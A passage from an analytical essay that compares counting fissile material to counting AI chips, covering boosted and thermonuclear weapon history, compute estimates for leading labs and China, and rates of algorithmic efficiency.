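2. The heat makes tritium fuse with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen.
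3. The fusion releases a burst of energetic neutrons.
4. Those neutrons split many more uranium or plutonium nuclei in the instant before the weapon flies apart.

The fusion itself adds little energy. Most of the extra yield comes from fissile material that the explosion would otherwise have scattered unused.

The United States first tested a boosted device on 25 May 1951, in the Greenhouse Item test at Enewetak. It yielded 45.5 kilotons, about twice what the same bomb would have yielded without boosting. Counting the bomb's fissile material would not have revealed the difference. But Item was an experiment to check the physics, and no boosted weapon had entered the American stockpile as late as 1954. Anyone who doubled their estimate of the stockpile's yields after the test would have been at least three years early.

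A state can also use boosting to save material, by keeping the same yield and putting less plutonium or uranium into each warhead. This may partly explain why India, which tested what may have been a boosted weapon in 1998, seems to have so many warheads for its plutonium. But Pakistan reportedly tested one in the same month and has about three times as many significant quantities per warhead as India, so boosting cannot be the whole explanation.

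Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so hardly any exists in nature and a state has to manufacture it (Goodwin, 2021, *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks*). A stock also shrinks by 5 to 6 percent a year unless the state replenishes it. A reactor can make tritium, but only by spending less time on plutonium, so the estimate of Israel's plutonium is up to 280 kg lower if the Dimona reactor made tritium for part of the time. In that case, Israel would have less plutonium but could well have a stronger program, because tritium increases the yield a weapon can get from a given amount of plutonium.

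Boosting brings a weapon's yield closer to the maximum that fission can provide, but does not raise that maximum. Nearly all the energy still comes from the fissile material, which releases at most 17 kilotons per kilogram. The largest boosted fission weapon ever tested, Britain's Orange Herald in 1957, yielded somewhat more than 700 kilotons.

### Two-stage thermonuclear weapons

A two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage that contains fusion fuel. It can exceed the fission ceiling because much of its energy comes from materials that aren't counted as fissile.

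Fusion fuel adds to a weapon's yield. Wellerstein puts the most common kind at 50 kilotons per kilogram fused, nearly three times the figure for fission. Ordinary uranium also adds yield, because the energetic neutrons from fusion can split its uranium-238 even though uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction. According to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, weapons that combine fission and fusion typically get about half their energy from each. Some of the fission energy comes from uranium that an enrichment plant would discard.

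On 1 November 1952, the United States tested its first two-stage device, which yielded 10.4 megatons. On 16 November it tested Ivy King, the largest pure fission device ever tested, which yielded about a twentieth as much. The largest nuclear explosion, the Soviet test of the Tsar Bomba in 1961, yielded 50 megatons. Getting that yield from fission alone would have required splitting every atom in about 2.9 tonnes of fissile material (50,000 kilotons ÷ 17 kilotons per kilogram), which is more than half of Pakistan's current stock of highly enriched uranium.

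Newer nuclear powers have made the same jump quickly. China's first test, in October 1964, yielded 22 kilotons, and its first two-stage test, in June 1967, yielded 3.3 megatons, or 150 times as much. North Korea's test yields rose from under one kiloton in 2006 to an estimated 200 to 300 kilotons in 2017, in a test that North Korea said was thermonuclear. The mix of warheads therefore matters a great deal in judging its arsenal. Sixty 20-kiloton warheads would have a combined yield of 1.2 megatons, while sixty 200-kiloton warheads would have a combined yield of 12 megatons. Kristensen and Korda think most of North Korea's actual warheads are the simpler, lower-yield kind, but that is a judgment about its weapon designers, and no estimate of its uranium stock could confirm it.

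A two-stage weapon still needs fissile material to start it, so a country with none cannot build one, however much fusion fuel and ordinary uranium it has. A country's fissile stock therefore limits how many two-stage weapons it can make, though it indicates very little about their yield.

### Miniaturization

Miniaturization means making a warhead small and light enough for missiles or other delivery systems. The usual measure is yield divided by the weight of the whole weapon. Fat Man weighed about 4,700 kg. Most of that was equipment needed to make less than a kilogram of plutonium undergo fission or to turn the device into a bomb an aircraft could drop. The W-76, which the United States developed in the 1970s for its Trident submarine missiles, weighs 164 kg by Wellerstein's figures and yields 100 kilotons.

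| Weapon | Total weight (kg) | Yield (kilotons) | Kilotons per kilogram of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Boy | 4,400 | 15 | 0.003 |
| Fat Man | 4,700 | 20 | 0.004 |
| W-76 | 164 | 100 | 0.61 |

The W-76 produces about 143 times as much yield per kilogram of weapon as Fat Man did. This reflects a fivefold increase in yield and a 29-fold reduction in weight, so most of the improvement is in how the military can use the warhead rather than in the size of the explosion. A commenter on Wellerstein's article cites a Soviet intelligence estimate that the W-76 weighs only 91.7 kg, which would raise its yield to about 1.1 kilotons per kilogram.

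Kilotons per kilogram is a good measure of a weapon's sophistication, but it does not show whether the weapon can be delivered. The two-stage device of November 1952 weighed 82 tons, according to Goodwin, and needed its own refrigeration plant. It yielded roughly 0.13 kilotons per kilogram, about thirty times as much as Fat Man, but no aircraft could have carried it. Soviet scientists called it an "installation". The Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon, weighed 23 kg and yielded 0.02 kilotons. That is about 0.0009 kilotons per kilogram, worse than Little Boy, but soldiers could carry it. Wellerstein finds that across American weapons, the radical weight cuts needed for a small battlefield weapon usually worsen the ratio.

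The US Navy's plans for missile submarines show the value of miniaturization most clearly. Goodwin, a former head of the weapons program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recounts that in 1956 the Navy was planning a giant submarine to carry three Jupiter missiles. It would have had to surface and spend about half an hour fueling and launching them. The Navy needed a warhead that yielded at least one megaton and weighed no more than 3,000 pounds, a yield-to-weight ratio of about 0.73 kilotons per kilogram. Los Alamos said it could deliver one by 1965. Edward Teller, the physicist representing Livermore, promised that by 1963 the laboratory would have a warhead with thirty times the yield-to-weight ratio of the best 1955 designs.

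With a warhead that light, the Navy could switch to Polaris, a much smaller missile that a submarine could launch from underwater. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in October 1960 with 16 missiles instead of three. Because a moratorium on testing had interrupted the work, the first warheads used some older technology and had only half the intended yield, so the improvement was about fifteenfold, which still satisfied the Navy. Goodwin is describing his own laboratory's triumph over its rival, so his account may be somewhat flattering, but the basic point doesn't depend on those details. The United States gained a force that could survive a surprise attack, and an estimate of its plutonium and uranium would not have revealed it.

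Outsiders who looked at delivery systems instead of material could also go wrong. In the late 1950s, Soviet rockets could lift much heavier loads than American ones, as the launch of Sputnik made obvious in 1957, and many Americans worried about a "missile gap". Goodwin calls this a false issue for nuclear weapons. The Soviet rockets were huge because they had to carry heavy warheads, so their size was partly a sign that the Soviet Union had not yet learned to build small ones.

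In 1964 Livermore tested the technology for the W-68, a warhead smaller again by a factor of more than four. It was small enough for one missile to carry several, each aimed at a different target. After that, neither the number of missiles nor their size was enough to tell an outsider how many warheads they could deliver.

### What the stock limits

A count of fissile material gives a fairly good limit on the number of weapons, because each weapon needs some. Experts who disagree about how much tend to differ by a factor of two, and at most by a factor of eight, the gap between the IAEA and its sharpest critics. Even with this limit, Kristensen and Korda base their estimates on the forces they can observe as well as on fissile material, and each source of evidence can correct the other. Judging China by its launchers alone, for example, would badly overestimate its arsenal. By their count,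 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles in January 2026 than either Russia or the United States, but its 620 warheads were only about a seventh of Russia's stockpile.

The amount of fissile material a country has only loosely limits the yield of its weapons. American weapons alone have ranged from the Davy Crockett's 0.02 kilotons to 25 megatons, a factor of more than a million, and the amount of fissile material accounts for only a small part of that range. It hardly limits how the weapons can be delivered. Two countries could have identical stocks, but one might have weapons that only a heavy bomber can carry while the other has weapons that fit inside a submarine.

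Hendrycks and colleagues support their analogy by writing that compute "significantly determines" what AI can do, and they liken this to the way fissile material "influences" the yield of a nuclear weapon. Fissile material does influence yield. If two fission weapons use the same fraction of their material, the one with more material has the higher yield. But Little Boy had more material than Fat Man and a lower yield, the Greenhouse Item test doubled the yield without more fissile material, and two-stage weapons get much of their energy from other materials. The quantity of fissile material influences yield without determining it, so it is weak support for the claim that compute "significantly determines" capability.

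Hendrycks and colleagues would have done better to compare compute with the number of weapons a state can build, which fissile material does limit. Their policy of keeping such weapons from terrorists does not depend on their claim about yield.

How badly a count misleads also depends on when one makes it. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, estimates that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. The first jump came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The rest, a factor of about 1,100 in fifteen years, came from better weapons, including the move to fusion. More plutonium could not have produced this second gain, because it would only have allowed more bombs with the same power for their weight.

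Then progress on this measure nearly stopped. Theodore Taylor, a weapon designer whom Wellerstein quotes, wrote in 1987 that the best thermonuclear warheads had reached about six kilotons per kilogram and that this was probably close to the practical limit. That is only about a fifth better than Grace's figure for 1960. In 1962 American designers thought they might reach 11 kilotons per kilogram in a 50-megaton bomb, but the United States never built it, and Wellerstein points out that the military had much more use for many medium-sized warheads than for a single enormous one. Missile warheads kept getting lighter for some years, but those designs are now old too. Wellerstein still listed the W-76, which dates from the 1970s, in the American stockpile in 2013.

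So it is fairly safe to assume that the conversion rate is known or changes slowly for a country that finished its weapon design work decades ago. That assumption was badly wrong for the United States between 1945 and the early 1960s, and for China between 1964 and 1967. Today it is least safe for North Korea, where outsiders are unsure of both the fissile material stock and the weapon designs.

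## What a chip count tells an outsider

An analyst who knows how much plutonium a country has needs only one more number, the amount in each warhead, to estimate how many warheads it could build. Estimating the compute behind a company's best model from its chip count takes several more numbers, and companies publish few of them. Two companies with the same chips can differ severalfold in the compute they put into a model, even if their algorithms are identical.

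### From chips to usable compute

A raw chip count means little because newer chips are much faster. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, compares peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 197,789 of Nvidia's A100s, a chip released in 2020, before the export controls of October 2022. It converts these to 62,363 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 each. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, imply about 2.5 for each of Nvidia's newer B200s. At these rates, 100,000 chips could equal 32,000 H100s if they were all A100s, or 250,000 if they were all B200s.

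Peak speed leaves out the chips' memory and the links between them. To train a large model, a developer splits the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a chip that is waiting for data isn't calculating. Memory and links also matter for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes both, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. According to Ansari, the revoked US executive order's rule for cloud companies covered clusters that exceeded both 100 gigabits a second of networking and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s.

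Some of the chips a company has paid for are not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to start work after the sale, or 12 million if they take six.

Developers then divide the running chips between training, experiments and serving users. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs got less than a quarter of the total.

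Putting the steps together:

**training compute = chips × peak speed of each × share running × share assigned to the run × share of peak speed achieved × time**

Suppose two developers each have 100,000 H100s and each trains a model for 90 days. The percentages below are invented, but none is extreme.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Installed and running | 95% | 75% |
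| Share of those assigned to the training run | 20% | 10% |
| Chips in the run | 19,000 | 7,500 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | 25% |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

Developer A puts four times as much compute into its model as Developer B, although the two differ by at most a factor of two at any one step. If B's chips were A100s, A would put in about thirteen times as much.

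The count does limit each developer to 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, which is what 100,000 H100s would perform at full speed. But A's training run uses under 8 percent of that limit and B's about 2 percent, so an outsider can infer little about either model from it. B could also move chips from serving users to training next quarter. And if B has been using its compute for experiments, it may be about to overtake A with better algorithms.

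### Who has the compute

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), is that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, so it shows where chips went, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent, by Epoch AI's count, and Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents.

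Ownership is a poor guide to who is building what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google rents much of its own to outside customers and uses more for search and advertising. Epoch AI therefore makes separate estimates of what the leading developers use. These are for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
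| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google and OpenAI use such similar amounts of compute that it is unclear which uses more, even though a count of the chips Google owns would suggest it has nearly three times as much as OpenAI.

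OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power to chips by assuming a mix of chip models. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar answer.

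The number of H100-equivalents that a given amount of power can support depends heavily on which chips are in the building. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt at OpenAI supported about 515,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 917,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, that would support about 156,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates 81,000, based on satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the likely chips.

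The evidence for Anthropic is thinner and less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 70 percent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, as Epoch AI suggests.

The ranking of two companies can be clear even when their estimated ranges overlap. If Epoch AI has the world's total of Nvidia chips wrong, its estimates for every company that uses them are wrong in the same direction, so the ranking may still be right. Epoch can therefore say that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, even though their ranges overlap.

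The estimates are also a year old. A country's plutonium stock rarely changes much in a year, but the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured.

### Smuggled, domestic and rented chips

Estimates for China are less certain than those for American companies. In its comparison of the United States and China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe. It leaves China out of its chart of planned data centers.

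Smuggling accounts for part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made the estimate in two ways:

- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The median was about 530,000.
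- It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The median was about 700,000.

The agreement between the two is reassuring, though some of the same cases appear in both. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent. Trade statistics offer a different kind of rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

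The high estimate of smuggled chips is 5.5 times the low one, almost exactly the same ratio as in the published estimates of North Korea's highly enriched uranium. But smuggled chips are only part of China's total, so the ratio for the total is smaller.

For China's domestic chips, the uncertainty is mostly about quality. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI compute in China, as measured by the speeds on specification sheets, but Epoch AI warns that these may not match real performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia does worldwide in 2026, and finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will be the main constraint until about 2028.

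Rented capacity is the largest unknown. Chinese companies can generally use chips in foreign data centers without breaking US export controls, and cloud providers do not publish how much capacity they rent to them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that cloud providers could have supplied, not a serious estimate of what they did supply.

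| What counts as China's compute, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | about 1.2 million |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.5 to 2.8 million |
| The same plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.2 to 11.8 million |

The rented chips help a Chinese developer train models today, so an estimate of what the developer can do now should include them. In a crisis, the American government could order the cloud companies to cut the developer off, and then only the chips in China would count. Rented chips would also be the easiest to count if governments required it, because the providers already have billing records, while nobody has such records for smuggled chips.

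### Compute and capability

Even a perfect estimate of compute would be useful only if compute tracks capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, produced the correlation of more than 95 percent that *Superintelligence Strategy* cites. Hendrycks was a co-author of both. The study was mainly about whether tests of AI safety really measure safety, but along the way it compared compute with general ability:

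1. The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models, which have been through only the initial stage of training, on a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They combined the scores into one capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. It captured 78 percent of the variation.
3. They estimated training compute, usually as 6 × the number of weights × the number of pieces of text in the training data.
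4. They ranked the models by compute and by capability and compared the rankings. The correlation was 96.5 percent.

This kind of correlation, Spearman's, uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the number of places by which a model's two ranks differ, and *n* is the number of models, it equals:

**1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))**

Suppose two rankings of 27 models agree perfectly, and then the first and second models trade places in one ranking, as do the third and fourth, and so on. Compute would pick the wrong winner in all thirteen of these pairs, yet the correlation would still be 99.2 percent, higher than in the study. At the study's 96.5 percent, a typical model is about two places out of position. That is impressive for sorting 27 models, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of the top two is better.

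The models in the study also ranged in size from half a billion weights to at least 70 billion. They all date from 2024 or earlier. Leading commercial models are hard to include in such a comparison because most developers of well-known models do not disclose their training compute, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes. The formula in the third step omits the compute that developers now use to refine a model after initial training or to let it work longer on each problem.

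Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, separated compute from the developer's methods. They collected 77 models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in a similar way. Within a family, compute explained more than 90 percent of the variation in general capability. Between families, the efficiency with which developers turned compute into capability varied widely. Their result has roughly this form:

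**capability ≈ *a* + *b* × log(compute)**

Each family has its own *a* and *b*. A higher conversion rate appears as a higher *a*, because multiplying compute by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so a lead in chips raises the score less than one might expect. Suppose each doubling adds 3 points on some test. A developer with twice its rival's compute gains 3 points from the extra compute, but still scores 2 points lower than the rival if the rival's methods add 5 points at equal compute.

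Among the leading companies, more compute may not have meant a better model. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind had a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model writes software with little supervision. Coding is only one ability, and the estimates are loose enough that Anthropic may have had more compute. But this uncertainty also shows how little a chip count tells an outsider, who could not determine from even the best public count which of the two had more chips, let alone which had the better model.

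Compute is much better evidence when the gap is enormous, as it is between OpenAI and a developer with a thousand chips.

### Why chips are not like plutonium

Plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so nearly all the plutonium a state made in the 1960s is still there and can produce as big an explosion as it could then. An A100 chip from 2020 still performs as many operations per second as it did when new, but rivals are buying Nvidia's B200, which performs about eight times as many.

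A company therefore has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of the world's compute. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a company that buys nothing loses 62 percent of its share in one year and 85 percent in two. Old chips can still be useful, though. IFP, an American think tank, found signs of falling demand for new chips of the H100's generation since early 2025, but the H200s already in data centers were still fully in use. An outsider should keep counting old chips, at their lower weight, until their owners switch them off.

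Most AI chips also do ordinary commercial work. The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to selecting advertisements, running other companies' models or serving cloud customers. The systems Meta uses to select what appears in an Instagram feed are large neural networks that run on the same kinds of chips as a chatbot. An owner can thus have a very large stock of chips without a serious program to build advanced AI.

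The owner can also change what the chips do, or who uses them, without moving any. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. The deal gave Anthropic a large part of xAI's compute without changing the number of chips in Memphis. A government could do something similar in an emergency by ordering cloud companies to hand their chips to a national project.

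Outsiders would find such a switch hard to see. A building's power use can reveal that it holds a lot of chips, but Ansari points out that power use alone is not enough to tell AI training from, say, climate simulation. Software that also analyzes network traffic and the activity of individual chips has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but the data center was cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to hide the training.

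### Legal thresholds and critical mass

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society, and report serious incidents. The threshold is somewhat like the IAEA's significant quantity, in that officials chose a round number and reaching it brings closer scrutiny.

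The IAEA's significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, at least has some basis in physics, because no bomb works below a critical mass, which varies with the design. Critics want a lower number, but they agree that a few grams is not enough for a bomb.

Nothing comparable happens at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer who increases training compute from 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP crosses the legal threshold. By Ruan and colleagues' formula, capability rises by the same amount between 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a range with no legal threshold.

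Ruan and colleagues examined several abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as if at a critical mass. They found that performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from smaller models. The curve can be steep, so a model may go from nearly always failing at a task to usually succeeding over a fairly narrow range of compute. But families of models convert compute into capability at different rates, so they reach the steep part at different amounts of compute. No single FLOP threshold could mark that point for all of them, and legislators would have to revise any threshold they chose as algorithms improved.

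The threshold also applies to a single model, while a significant quantity is an amount of material. A company running 1,000 H100s at 30 percent of peak speed would need more than a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. OpenAI would have needed less than six hours if it could have put all the computing capacity it had at the end of 2025 into one run. A chip count can therefore show that a small company is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. For the largest developers, it only confirms that they could have crossed it many times.

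Regulators mostly have to take the developer's word on whether they did. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking reported training compute, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure a state's plutonium themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a full check between rival states, in which inspectors would have to confirm that the declared training runs happened as described, account for the rest of the time on known chips, and rule out hidden data centers. Even proof that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations would not establish that it was safe. The inspecting state would need a separate analysis to decide whether the limit addressed the danger it was worried about.

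## Algorithmic efficiency as the counterpart of weapon design

A boosted weapon gets more yield from the same plutonium, and a better training method gets more capability from the same compute. Weapon designers can state their gain in kilotons, but AI capability has no such unit. Researchers therefore fix a level of performance and ask how much less compute a developer now needs to reach it:

**gain in algorithmic efficiency = compute needed in the base year ÷ compute needed now, for the same performance**

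**effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year**

Suppose a developer needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach some test score in 2023 and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2025. Training became ten times as efficient, so a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 has an effective compute of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023 terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to having a larger fleet of chips, but an outside observer would count the same number of chips as before.

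The faster algorithms improve, the more AI progress an analyst misses by counting only chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Ruan and colleagues found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so an analyst who tracked only physical compute would miss about 41 percent of the year's improvement (ln 3 ÷ ln 15). If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the analyst would miss about 59 percent.

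### Measuring the rate

The simplest way to measure the rate is to draw a line on a graph:

1. Pick a level of performance, such as a score on a test.
2. For each year, find the model that reached it with the least training compute.
3. Fit a line through these points and read off how fast the compute falls.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. They suspected that this figure understated progress because it leaves out abilities that first became possible during those years. If the old methods could not have reached an ability with any realistic amount of compute, the efficiency gain is astronomical and not very informative. Weapon design has the same problem, since no improvement to Fat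 Man's efficiency would have produced the 10.4 megatons of the first two-stage device.

The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is a nearly threefold reduction each year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

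Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this estimate a wide 95 percent range, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a few years, so analysts have few data points from which to estimate a trend. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, which performs similarly, and trained it with about a fifth of the compute. A trend based on those two models alone would imply progress of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, times a year.

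More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Like Ruan and colleagues, it treats capability as a term for the developer's methods plus a multiple of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, the term for methods rose by 0.297 a year, and the multiplier on the logarithm was 0.168. A year's improvement in methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about 6.

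*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates ten times that rate. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. Followers can learn from leaders and train on their models' outputs, so the figure is better for judging how soon a follower could match an existing model than how fast the leaders are improving.

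Much of the recent improvement comes after the initial stage of training, when a reasoning model learns to write out its working before it answers. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved. Part of this gain shifts compute from training to use, because the model needs compute to write out its working every time someone asks a question. Still, the change in method can be large enough that training compute no longer tracks quality. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, by putting more effort into the later training of a smaller model.

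Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. The estimate's author adds that his answer might change from day to day.

Better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold a year to algorithms after allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines an estimate of this kind with three estimates for training. He gives the running cost half the weight and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5.

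Experiments on small models give the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. With data and model size held constant, progress was about 1.6 times a year since 2019. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and also found about 1.6 times a year, even though they let the data improve.

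| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small language models, fixed data | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, improving data | 1.6× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Tadepalli | Training and running models, combined | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models on many tests | 6× |
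| Epoch AI | All stages of training, best guess | 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model | 60× |

The rate also differs between abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the best scores developers got from a given amount of initial training compute stayed close to those predicted from earlier models, but in mathematics they kept rising. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for leading developers, but twofold or tenfold would not be very surprising, and the figure may be wrong for the particular ability that matters.

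### Gains that depend on scale

An annual rate of algorithmic progress treats a better algorithm as if it multiplied everyone's compute by the same number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their combined saving was little more than a third of the product of their separate savings, which suggests that the effects of several innovations partly overlap.

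The Transformer, by contrast, had an advantage that grew with scale over the design it replaced, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard, which takes more compute with either design.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

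| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between the size of a model and its training data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on the size of the training run, and they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain might be about twentyfold, less than chips improve in a decade under Moore's law.

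Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility and judged the effect negligible in their data. But their later models also tended to use more compute, so a statistical model can easily attribute gains from scale to the passage of time. An experiment can separate the two, and the gap between 7.9 and 29 is hard to explain away. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is much less secure. Their largest model had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI criticizes them for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, a difference that better data or many small innovations might account for.

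If the gain depends on scale, capability no longer follows from a simple product of chips and efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast two formulas, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

**simple product: *C* = *A* × *T***

**extreme scale dependence: *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T***

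In the second formula, a developer can use only as much algorithmic quality as its compute allows.

| Compute (*T*) | Algorithms (*A*) | Capability, simple product | Capability, extreme scale dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

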